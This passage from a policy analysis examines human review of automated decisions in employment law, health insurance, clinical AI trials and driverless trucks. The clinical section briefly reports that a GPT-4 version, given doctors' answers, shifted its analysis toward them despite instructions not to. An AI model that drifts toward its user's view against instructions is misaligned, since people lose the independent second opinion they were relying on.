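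The federation's examples are more informative. Amazon's delivery app docks drivers for delays caused by traffic jams or locked gates and can cut them off automatically, often with little chance to appeal. Nurses who find shifts through an app called ShiftKey have their pay set by algorithms and can rarely speak to a person about it. These are strong reasons to want a human reviewer, but the final law doesn't help most of these workers, because the August amendments limited it to employees. It may not cover Diallo's case either. He worked under a fixed contract, and a program that merely acts on an expiry date might not meet the law's definition of an automated decision system, which must derive from machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI.

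The unions also made an argument that applies even when the score is right. "Bosses should have souls," said Lorena Gonzalez, the federation's president (BenefitsPRO, 2025). This is a version of the dignity argument for human decisions. Suppose the packer really did work at 82 items an hour because their child was in hospital. The score would be accurate, but whether to dismiss the packer would still be an ethical question about how much patience an employer owes someone in that position.

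SB 947 does little for this packer. The reviewer must check whether the output is accurate, complete and not misleading, but can do so without asking whether dismissal is a fair response. A generous reviewer might call the score "incomplete" because it leaves out the reason, but the law doesn't require that reading. When defending the earlier version of SB 7, the sponsors argued that someone who missed a quota because of an emergency should be able to explain why. Legislators removed the rights to correct data and to appeal, which would have guaranteed such a conversation.

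### What employers objected to

The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition and thanked Newsom for the veto. CalChamber (2025) called SB 7 a "sweeping approach" and offered to work on something more targeted. Employers mostly didn't defend dismissal by software alone. In letters to the committees, they expressed sympathy for workers dismissed solely because of an automated tool, but objected to everything else the bills would have regulated.

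Opponents' best argument was against SB 947 as introduced, which required an independent investigation whenever a system "assists" a decision, whether the software contributed 1% or 99%. A manager who dismissed someone for theft after an ordinary investigation might have had to commission a second, independent one because a scheduling program had shown who was on shift. Limiting the duty to decisions that relied primarily on the system solved this problem, but it gave employers an incentive to describe the system's score as a minor factor.

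Employers also gave the example of a camera that detects a worker without protective equipment. Requiring a separate investigation to corroborate this could delay the response to a real danger. The final wording handles this case well because the reviewer can check the picture, which is part of the system's data, to see whether the worker is wearing a helmet. The picture is good evidence by itself, whereas the packer's rate of 82 items an hour needs some context. The legislature could have treated the two differently, for example by requiring outside evidence where a score summarises behaviour over time, but it chose one standard for both.

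Employers argued that supervisors can't watch everyone, so many workplaces have to rely mainly on tracking to measure productivity. That is true, but it doesn't show that a check is impractical, because someone can find out whether the conveyor belt was running without watching the packer for 160 hours.

Small businesses had a better complaint about appeals, because a restaurant with one manager has nobody who wasn't involved in the original decision and might have to pay an outsider to hear the case. Employers also cited a consultancy's estimate that SB 7 would cost Californian businesses more than $1 billion a year if even a fraction of employees appealed or requested their data. The estimate was for a version of the bill with the appeal right, so it isn't a useful guide to the cost of SB 947.

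Local governments also opposed SB 947. They complained that nobody had given them examples of misuse by public employers, and pointed out that union contracts already let many of their employees challenge a dismissal. The law partly accommodates the point about contracts by letting a union and an employer opt out if their agreement explicitly waives the law, sets out the terms of work and protects staff from algorithmic management in some other way.

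### Colorado presumes that a visible score had an effect

Colorado's SB 26-189 applies from 1 January 2027, six months before California's SB 947, and unlike the California law it covers hiring. The states also differ in how they decide whether software played a role in a decision. Under the Colorado Attorney General's rules of November 2026, if the person who made a hiring decision saw a score, the state presumes that the score influenced the decision unless the employer shows that it didn't.

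Suppose a recruiter sees that the software has scored an applicant 58 out of 100, then reads the CV and rejects the applicant. SB 947 wouldn't help the applicant because it doesn't cover hiring. Even if it did, the recruiter could answer that the CV was the main reason. That answer isn't enough in Colorado, because seeing the score first can make the CV look worse. The employer would need stronger evidence, such as a dated note showing that the recruiter rejected the applicant before opening the score, or proof that the applicant lacked a licence the job legally requires.

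The presumption that software influenced a decision makes sense because the employer holds nearly all the evidence. An applicant doesn't know what was on the recruiter's screen, and recruiters may not know how much a score affected them. The presumption will sometimes be wrong, since reviewers do ignore scores, as many did in the European Commission's experiment. But it only helps to settle whether software influenced the decision, not whether the rejection was unfair.

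The rule could also change how employers use scores. The easiest way to show that a score had no influence is to hide it until the recruiter has made a preliminary decision. Some experiments suggest that people work better with algorithms when they make their own judgement first, so an employer trying to avoid legal trouble might also review applicants better. Less welcome, an employer could let the software reject weak applicants before any recruiter sees them. The employer could then hardly deny that the software had influenced the result, but those applicants would get no human attention.

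### Platform workers in the European Union

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers work organised through digital platforms, such as driving for Uber or delivering meals. Its rules on automated decisions protect employees and also the self-employed, whom California dropped in August. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Because a directive binds governments, workers generally can't enforce it directly against a private company, so a courier in a country that missed the deadline may have to wait for these protections.

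Article 10 of the directive requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract. The Dutch case against Uber concerned such decisions. Unlike the GDPR, the directive makes no exception for consent or contracts. To prevent rubber-stamping, it also adds duties that SB 947 lacks. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their systems effectively, and those staff must have the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so.

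The ban on punishing reviewers deals with a pressure that other rules mostly don't address, and that some staff in Polish job centres faced from their managers. It doesn't prevent less direct pressure, such as giving reviewers 200 cases a day.

Article 10 also requires platforms to evaluate, at least every two years and with workers' representatives involved, how automated decisions affect the people who work for them. If an evaluation reveals a high risk of discrimination or shows that decisions violated people's rights, the platform must act, if necessary by changing the system or ceasing to use it. An evaluation could find, for example, that the software suspends migrants more often than others.

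Under Article 11, workers can demand an explanation of an automated decision and discuss it with a contact person who has the necessary competence, training and authority. California's legislators removed a provision for such a conversation. If the platform suspends an account, it must give written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. The worker can ask for a review and must get a substantiated written reply within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, pay compensation.

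Uber and Lyft opposed similar duties in California. According to the Senate committee's analysis, they argued that a ballot measure, Proposition 22, already gives drivers an appeal when the companies close their accounts, and that a 2025 law lets drivers bargain over how closures work. As the companies say, negotiated rules can adapt more easily than a statute. But a driver who loses access to the app before any agreement exists depends on the company's own procedure. SB 947 could have set a minimum for that period and let later agreements replace it, as it does for unionised employees.

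### The federal challenge to state laws

The US federal government is trying to stop states from regulating AI separately. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, but on 11 December President Donald Trump signed an executive order aimed at curbing those laws. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. It also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with such laws, and called for a proposal for a federal law to override state AI laws. It singled out Colorado's 2024 AI law, claiming that it could force models to produce false results to avoid discrimination.

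Supporters of the order argue that companies can't build products for fifty different sets of rules. The contrast between California and Colorado partly supports this, because a national employer using the same software in both states will have to ask whether it relied "primarily" on a score in one and whether a recruiter merely saw the score in the other. The argument is weaker for the duty to review a dismissal, because employers already deal with different employment laws in every state, and a warehouse operator can check a packer's score in California without changing the software it uses in Texas.

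Overriding a state law takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, so an executive order can't do it. A court would need a legal ground, such as a conflict with existing federal law or an unconstitutional burden on interstate trade. Newsom signed SB 947 more than nine months after the order, and Colorado's rules followed in November. Unless Congress or a court intervenes, employers must comply with Colorado's law from January 2027 and with California's from July.

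## Medicine and health insurance: when a doctor must review the machine

California's workplace law allows any human to check a dismissal, but many American states have long required a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023, an investigation by the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum showed how little such a review can involve.

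### Refusals at 1.2 seconds each

Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, used a program called PXDX to check whether the company accepted the tests and treatments on a claim for the patient's diagnosis. If it didn't, the program marked the claim for refusal. According to former employees, company doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, and one said that signing 50 took about ten seconds. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, including 121,000 refused by one doctor, and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

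Nick van Terheyden, a doctor insured through Cigna, received one of these refusals for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna called the test medically unnecessary. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency, although doctors find deficiencies by testing. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor reviewed the file and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. Two Cigna doctors had already signed refusals, so another signature from inside the company would probably not have helped. In one document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal.

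Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system sped up payment for routine screenings and didn't deny anyone care, because the reviews took place after treatment. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built PXDX, defended it as a way to save money. Manual review would mean hiring many more doctors, and he argued that everyone gains when insurers don't pay for unneeded care.

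A duty to review can also protect patients by making refusals more expensive, even if no reviewer ever catches a mistake. Former executives said that an ordinary refusal could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay small claims. PXDX made refusing them cheap. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per claim. If each refusal had needed a real review, the company would probably have kept paying. Other customers may pay for this protection through higher premiums.

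### What SB 1120 adds to a doctor's signature

The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), which has applied since 1 January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that decision.

California already had most of this rule. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 1120* (2024), existing law allowed only such a clinician to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Under that law alone, a doctor who signed 50 refusals in ten seconds could still have claimed to comply.

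SB 1120 goes further by requiring the clinician to decide "by reviewing and considering" the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. Nobody can do that in 1.2 seconds, so time stamps alone could prove a violation. Californian insurers already had to give each claim a "thorough, fair and objective investigation". A former state insurance commissioner told ProPublica that a review lasting seconds hardly met that standard, but the new wording makes a violation easier to prove.

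SB 1120 is less useful against a hurried review. A later ProPublica report, republished by the doctors' group PNHP, found that Cigna gave its doctors a target of four minutes for deciding whether to approve a treatment in advance. Day, a former Cigna doctor, recalled colleagues complaining that this was too short to do the job well. At that pace, the 300,000 refusals would have taken 20,000 hours, which is two months of full-time work for nearly 60 doctors. That would be much better than 100 hours, but the law sets no minimum time, and a regulator would struggle to show that a doctor who had the file open for four minutes didn't "consider" it.

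The law also covers any "algorithm, or other software tool", which matters because PXDX is little more than a list. In KFF Health News' *Red and Blue States Alike Want To Limit AI in Insurance*, a Cigna spokesperson says the company's process for denying claims "is not powered by AI", but that wouldn't exempt it in California. Insurers must also let regulators inspect their tools, review the tools' results periodically and make sure no tool relies solely on data about groups of patients.

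Insurers may still let software approve care by itself. The legislature requires a doctor only for refusals, because a wrongful refusal can leave a patient untreated, while a wrongful approval costs the insurer money. Three insurers' associations opposed the bill unless legislators removed the clinician's final say. The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, sponsored the bill.

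Even a careful reviewer may be unable to change the most important decision. Cigna's doctors didn't write the list of accepted tests, and someone at the company had already weighed $2.4 million a year against what its presentation called "a negative customer experience". SB 1120 requires an insurer's criteria to follow clinical principles, but deciding how much a possible benefit to a patient is worth requires an ethical judgement, which a doctor reviewing a single file can't make for the company.

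### Other states' laws

Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed laws on insurers' use of AI in 2025. Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists laws in Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Illinois, Iowa, Utah and Washington. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026), a review by the law firm Holland & Knight, also covers Indiana and a second law in Maryland.

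Many of these laws forbid insurers to use AI as the "sole" basis for a refusal. That wording would be weak against a system like Cigna's, because the insurer could reply that a doctor also signed the refusal. Arizona's law is better because, as the American Medical Association describes it, a medical director must review each denial individually and exercise independent medical judgement, without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation. This requirement doesn't depend on the use of AI, so nobody has to argue about whether a list counts as AI. But the law doesn't specify how much review is enough. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told KFF Health News that most of the state laws he has seen don't specify this, and that people tend over time to sign whatever the computer suggests.

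Some states will also collect data on refusals. Insurers in Washington must report how many requests for advance approval they denied with the help of AI. In Maryland, insurers must report their refusals every quarter, and the insurance commissioner may investigate a significant increase. Regulators could use these figures to detect a system like PXDX within its first few months, which a patient could not do from a single refusal letter.

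None of these laws protects most people who get insurance through their employer. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) explains that most of these people belong to plans that the employer funds itself, which federal law generally exempts from state insurance rules. Those plans must give members a "full and fair" review, but federal regulators haven't said what this means when software does the reviewing. The Department of Labor sued a large claims administrator for refusing claims in bulk without evaluating each one, and the settlement created a fund for the people affected.

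### When review reduces errors

These laws are based on the assumption that a doctor who really reviews the machine's output will improve it. Whether this is true depends on three numbers: the share of cases the machine gets wrong (*e*), the share of those errors the reviewer corrects (*c*), and the share of correct outputs the reviewer wrongly changes (*w*).

The errors that the reviewer fails to correct make up *e*(1 − *c*) of all cases. The reviewer's own new errors can only come from outputs that were right, so they make up (1 − *e*)*w*. Together:

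error rate after review = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

Review helps if this is lower than *e*, which happens when the reviewer corrects more cases than they spoil, or *ec* > (1 − *e*)*w*. Rearranging gives the condition

*e* > *w* / (*c* + *w*).

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the machine's errors and spoils 2% of its correct outputs. If the machine is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, the reviewer corrects 50 and spoils 18 of the other 900. That leaves 68 errors, so review cuts the error rate from 10% to 6.8%. If the machine is wrong in only 20 cases, the reviewer corrects 10 but spoils about 20 of the other 980, and the error rate rises from 2% to about 3%. This reviewer reduces errors only if the machine is wrong more than about 3.8% of the time.

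The example assumes that the reviewer behaves the same way with both machines. In practice, automation bias may lower *c* for the more accurate machine, but it may also lower *w*, because a reviewer who rarely disagrees rarely spoils a correct output. A reviewer who always agrees with the machine has *c* = 0 and *w* = 0 and leaves the error rate unchanged.

The example also counts all errors as equally bad. Suppose the 1,000 cases are claims refused by an insurer's software, 20 of them wrongly, and a wrongful refusal is five times as bad as paying an unjustified claim. The reviewer prevents 10 wrongful refusals, which count as 50, and causes about 20 unjustified payments, which count as 20. The review therefore reduces the total harm even though it increases the number of errors. A legislature may be right to require a doctor to review refusals, even if this raises the overall error rate.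 The factor of five is an ethical judgement that a trial cannot determine.

### Doctors with AI against AI alone

Most medical trials of AI compare how well doctors do with and without it. To judge a rule that gives the doctor the final say, we also need to know how well the AI does alone. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors each answer 16 exam-style questions about skin diseases. The doctors answered each question, saw the AI's answer with its sources, and then made a final choice. This produced 736 decisions and lets us calculate accuracy for the doctors alone, the doctors with AI, and the AI alone.

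Without AI, the doctors were wrong 29% of the time. With it they were wrong 17.4% of the time, so the AI clearly helped them. But the published counts imply that the AI alone was wrong in only 92 cases, or 12.5%. The doctors gave the right final answer in 31 of those 92 cases (*c* = 34%) and a wrong one in 67 of the 644 cases where the AI was right (*w* = 10.4%). At these rates, giving doctors the final say reduces errors only if the AI is wrong more than about 24% of the time. If a better model were wrong in 7% of cases and the doctors behaved the same way, the final error rate would be about 14%, twice that of the model alone.

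The AI's sources sometimes helped doctors and sometimes misled them. Among doctors who first answered correctly and then saw a wrong answer from the AI, 15 of the 23 who thought a source supported the AI gave up their answer, compared with 2 of the 25 who thought no source did. A regulator would want doctors to check citations, but doing so can mislead them if a source only seems to support the AI's answer.

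Exam questions put the doctor at a disadvantage because the text contains all the available information. A doctor in a clinic can examine the patient, ask another question or notice that the patient is too short of breath to finish a sentence. As with the Allegheny screeners, that independent information could raise *c* considerably, so the experiment provides little evidence about doctors who have it.

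Earlier studies found the same pattern, though. *RareLens* (2026), a paper on an AI system for rare diseases, cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together were on average less accurate than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to reduce accuracy where the AI was better than the human. This fits the formula, because someone who is worse at a task than the machine will often be wrong when they disagree with it. Those studies predate today's models, but the doctors in *RareLens* also did worse with AI than the AI did alone, although it improved their performance substantially.

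When and how doctors receive AI advice may affect their accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial with 50 doctors in which access to GPT-4 raised the median score on difficult cases only from 74% to 76%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a later trial of a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had set up to work with the doctor. It gave its own assessment and listed where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor's. The 70 doctors scored 75% without AI, 82% if they saw the AI's opinion after forming their own, and 85% if they saw it first. The AI alone scored 87% according to the paper's results section (90% according to the abstract), not significantly different from the doctors with AI. The researchers graded only 30 answers by the AI alone, so they could easily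 have missed a gap of a few points. Still, giving doctors the final say seems to have reduced accuracy much less than in the earlier trial.

Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first also did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. This counts against the advice that reviewers should decide before they see the machine's suggestion, although experiments on other tasks support that advice. One possible reason is that when the AI received the doctor's answers along with the case, it seems to have shifted its analysis toward them despite instructions not to, so the doctor did not get an independent second opinion.

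Doctors can also lose accuracy by giving the machine too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports on a study of 227 radiologists in which an AI model read chest X-rays better than most of them, yet access to it did not improve their performance on average. The researchers found that the radiologists underweighted its output. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), by contrast, AI help more than doubled the odds of a correct diagnosis. That model alone was right 97.7% of the time. If a reviewer corrected half of its errors but also changed more than about 1.2% of its correct diagnoses to wrong ones, review would add more errors than it removed.

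All these tests used written cases or stored images. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* describes a trial with real patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. Among more than 9,000 patients, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those whose clinicians had AI help and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment, the estimate favoured AI, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The AI never treated patients on its own, so the trial can't show what difference it made that clinicians had the final say.

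### One radiologist instead of two

The MASAI trial, the largest trial of AI in medical screening, tested a reduction in human review. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the trial, according to Lund University, AI gave each scan a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

The trial randomised almost 106,000 women. Sánchez reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 with standard double reading, while their reading work fell by 44% and they raised no more false alarms among healthy women. A programme could still find more cancers at screening but miss dangerous ones that surface before the next appointment. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), the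 trial's final paper, therefore counted these too. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, so the new method was at least no worse. Nobody yet knows whether it saves lives, or how many of the additional cancers would never have caused harm.

MASAI shows that a screening programme can safely drop many second readings if AI selects the scans that still get two. It doesn't show that AI could read scans alone, because at least one radiologist looked at every scan. A law requiring two radiologists for each mammogram, much as the AI Act requires two people to verify a biometric match, would have forbidden the better method.

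The remaining radiologist may be a weak safeguard when the AI is wrong. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was right, both the least and the most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%, which are the values of *c* in the formula. The researchers made 12 of 40 suggestions wrong, far more than a real product would, and no patient depended on the answers. In a smaller study, ten British readers detected 71% of a set of cancers without AI, but only 39% with an AI that had failed to mark them.

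Training doesn't reliably prevent this. Sánchez also cites a trial of 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received advice with deliberate errors reasoned less accurately than those who received advice without them. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

### What happens to the reviewer over time

A reviewer's *c* and *w* can change after a hospital introduces AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists who used AI to look for blood clots in the lungs on more than 100,000 scans. They rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped looking as hard. We can't tell which from the rate of disagreement. Patients' mortality didn't change, which is mildly reassuring.

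The best-known evidence that doctors lose skill comes from a 2025 Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez appraises. Four centres had introduced AI that marks possible adenomas on the screen during colonoscopies. Adenomas are growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The study compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the AI and the three months after. The share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

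If AI caused this, the doctors had come to depend on it within weeks. But the study wasn't randomised, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, and there are no data on whether the doctors would have recovered. In a randomised trial elsewhere, using AI raised the share of examinations in which doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. A clinic that always uses AI may therefore find more adenomas even if its doctors get worse at finding them without it.

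Loss of skill is a bigger problem when the law relies on doctors to catch the machine's errors, because they need that skill to notice an adenoma the AI has missed. Under such a law, hospitals would have good reason to test doctors regularly without AI, and Sánchez proposes evaluating such tests as a safety measure.

Even the most skilled doctor can't notice some failures. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program from Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone independent had evaluated it. When researchers checked it on 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alarms were false. The doctors had seen one alarm at a time, but measuring *e* required counting them all. Without *e*, a hospital can't know whether review by doctors is helping.

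### Letting the machine prescribe

Doctors usually supervise AI that deals with patients. According to *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), medical chatbots have mostly worked with clinicians who read the transcripts, and patients get prescriptions only after a physician's review. At one French company, a doctor rates each of the chatbot's replies within 15 minutes.

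Regulators have accepted less human review for narrow tasks. Sánchez describes a system that examines photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes and gives a result without a specialist checking it. In a trial with 900 people, it detected the damage in 87% of those who had it and correctly cleared 91% of those who did not, which met the targets set with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Pranav Rajpurkar, whose group ran the study of 227 radiologists, similarly proposes that AI read the X-rays where its confidence is high, and that doctors read the rest and see its advice only when they are unsure.

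Utah has gone further by testing AI that renews certain routine prescriptions for people with chronic conditions without a doctor's approval. The state runs the pilot in a regulatory "sandbox", which lets companies test products under supervision and adapted rules. In May 2026, Silverboard and colleagues described the pilot as a way to help the state decide whether wider use needs more safeguards.

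The case for the pilot is strongest for patients who would otherwise run out of tablets because they can't get an appointment. The medical objection is that a renewal can also be a check-up. A patient who has taken the same blood pressure drug for years may have become pregnant or developed a kidney problem, and software will detect the change only if its questions cover it or it has the relevant record. Doctors' financial interest in keeping the appointments doesn't invalidate this objection.

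Utah's pilot also reverses the arrangement in the insurance laws, which let software approve a request but require a doctor to make any denial. Wrongly approving payment for a drug is harmless to the patient, but wrongly renewing a prescription can be dangerous, so a rule based on the same reasoning would have a doctor check the renewals. The state could test whether these checks are worthwhile by having doctors decide a random sample of requests without seeing the AI's decisions, then comparing both sets of decisions with the patients' outcomes.

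The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in January 2025, would allow an AI system to qualify as a practitioner that can prescribe drugs if the state concerned permits it and the FDA has authorised the system. Silverboard and colleagues noted in May 2026 that Congress had yet to pass significant legislation on AI in healthcare, and any bill still pending when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Even if the bill passed, states could refuse permission. Delaware enacted a law in April 2026 that prohibits licensing any nonhuman entity as a physician, physician assistant or nurse.

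## Driverless trucks: proposals to require a person on board

Since 2023, California's legislature has considered three bills to require a human operator on board autonomous vehicles that carry goods. A doctor can take a few minutes to review a prescription, but a truck at 65 miles an hour covers 29 metres every second, so an operator in the cab has to watch the road constantly and take over before a mistake becomes a crash. Whether an operator prevents crashes is a technical question, and a difficult one because people are bad at watching machines that rarely fail.

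### Three bills and a change of rules

In 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) didn't let companies test autonomous vehicles above 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes), but it was considering whether to change this. AB 316, a bill by Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, would have required a human operator by law, preventing the DMV from allowing these trucks to drive with no one on board. The Teamsters union (2024), which represents many truck drivers, says that more than 90% of the state's lawmakers voted for the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

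In 2024 the Assembly passed a nearly identical bill, AB 2286, by 70 votes to 1, and Newsom vetoed that too. The third attempt, AB 33, would instead have let driverless trucks run between depots but required an operator in any autonomous vehicle, large or small, that delivers goods to a home or shop, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 33* (2025). It would also have required the DMV to report by 2031 or later on whether the rule was still needed. The Assembly passed it by 57 votes to 7, but LegiScan's *CA AB33* (2025) shows that it went to the Senate's inactive file in September 2025.

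The DMV then lifted its ban on 28 April 2026. According to Covington's *California’s New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a company must test its trucks first with a driver on board and then without one before it may apply to carry freight commercially. Each test phase requires 500,000 miles, including 100,000 in California. Ten trucks each driving 500 miles a day would finish a phase in 100 days. California requires a person on board only during the first phase. That driver must monitor the surroundings, the vehicle and the automated system, and be able to take over immediately, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026).

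In August 2026, Aurora and Kodiak received California's first permits for self-driving trucks, which still require a safety driver. Days earlier, Teamsters California had asked a court to repeal the rules. The union argues that the DMV avoided a required study of the economic impact and didn't properly weigh the risk to other road users, according to *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026).

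The federal government may settle the matter first. Chenoweth (2026) notes in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* that states are writing their own rules because no federal ones exist. The AMERICA DRIVES Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2025, would let autonomous trucks travel between states with nobody on board and override state rules that prevent this. The Transportation Department also favours expansion. Garner-Bunch (2026) describes in *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks* a federal plan from October to move automated vehicles, including trucks, from limited to broader use.

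### Safety and jobs

The Teamsters' safety argument starts with robotaxis, which have injured pedestrians and blocked emergency crews in San Francisco. A driverless truck can weigh ten times as much as a robotaxi. Aguiar-Curry argued for AB 33 on the grounds that an operator can step in when something unexpected happens.

The argument about jobs doesn't depend on any of this. Preserving a job was one of the nine purposes of human involvement that Crootof and colleagues listed, and requiring an operator would serve that purpose even if the operator had nothing to do. Estimates of the jobs at stake vary a lot. Fortune (2023) reported that Lorena Gonzalez of the state labour federation put the loss at a quarter of a million. Reports on the 2026 lawsuit give 200,000 (Carscoops' *Teamsters Sue California Claiming Driverless Semis Threaten 200,000 Jobs* (2026)) or around 400,000 (Bonk (2026), in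 *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*). The union has a point that somebody should study the question, since the figures for one lawsuit differ by a factor of two. But even a good study couldn't determine how much of the cost of a new technology drivers should bear, or whether paying people to watch trucks would help them more than paying for retraining or early retirement.

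Manufacturers claim that driverless trucks will save lives and relieve a shortage of drivers, and they called the bills a ban on the technology. Teamsters Joint Council 7's *CALIFORNIA TEAMSTERS, ELECTED OFFICIALS ANNOUNCE REINTRODUCTION OF AV HUMAN OPERATOR BILL* records Aguiar-Curry's reply that AB 2286 explicitly allowed testing and deployment with an operator. The bill did allow this, but requiring an operator would remove most of the commercial gain from driverless trucks. An operator qualified to drive the truck costs about as much as a driver, and federal limits on working hours would still force the truck to stop.

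Newsom treated the regulation of driverless trucks and their effect on jobs as separate issues. In *AB 316 Veto Message*, Newsom (2023) argued that the DMV could already regulate these trucks and suspend permits, and he ordered a state agency to develop recommendations on jobs. In *AB 2286 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) added that 35 jurisdictions had authorised testing and that California was the only state to prohibit it. This comparison shows that California was unusual but doesn't establish that its policy was wrong. Newsom doesn't discuss in either message whether a person in the cab would prevent crashes.

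### Why it is hard to watch a reliable machine

In *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about industrial plants and aircraft, Lisanne Bainbridge warned that people who supervise automated systems lose practice and find it hard to stay alert. She argued that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the parts they couldn't work out how to automate. These are usually the hardest parts. Bainbridge concluded that someone who has to take over in a crisis needs more skill than an ordinary operator, and that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training. The doctors who found fewer adenomas after working with AI may have lost practice in this way.

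The other difficulty is keeping the operator attentive. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer tick around a dial for two hours and report when it made a double jump. They missed roughly one jump in six during the first half hour and one in four afterwards. The volunteers had about two dozen jumps to report each hour. If a truck needs help once every 50,000 miles and covers 500 miles a day, its operator will have to act once in a hundred working days.

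Regaining control also takes time. Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation and found an average of about 2.7 seconds, with slower responses from people holding a phone or tablet. At 65 miles an hour, a truck travels 78 metres in that time. In a simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton (2017), 26 drivers took over when prompted, with no emergency. The fastest needed 1.9 seconds and the slowest 25.7, which at this speed is almost 750 metres. People react faster when they see danger, so the slowest times exaggerate the problem. But these studies measure only how long drivers take to start driving. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds for their steering to become steady.

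Nearly all these experiments used cars in simulators, and professional test drivers should do better than members of the public. But timing usually started when an alarm sounded. If the truck doesn't detect its own mistake, no alarm sounds, and the operator has to notice the danger unaided.

A safety driver can still be useful, especially early in testing, when the software fails often enough to give the driver practice and a reason to stay alert. Companies can also shorten shifts, use a camera to check where the driver is looking, or put a second person in the cab. A safety driver becomes less useful as the software improves, so a permanent requirement would apply longest to the trucks that are hardest to supervise.

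### What happened in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

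| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle. The car is doing 44 mph. |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | The software switches between "vehicle" and "other", then settles on "bicycle". With each switch it discards her earlier movements, so it doesn't predict that she will cross. |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as "other" again, partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her. |
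| 1.2 | It recognises a bicycle directly ahead. It is too late to steer around her, and a one-second delay begins. |
| 0.2 | The delay ends. An alarm sounds and the car begins to slow down. |
| 0.02 | Vasquez takes the steering wheel. |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph. |

Uber had programmed the delay to stop the car from braking hard for things that weren't there. During that second, the software checked the hazard and relied on the operator to act, but the alarm sounded only afterwards. Even the fastest driver in the simulator study would have needed more than nine times the 0.2 seconds that remained. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking so that the two systems wouldn't interfere with each other.

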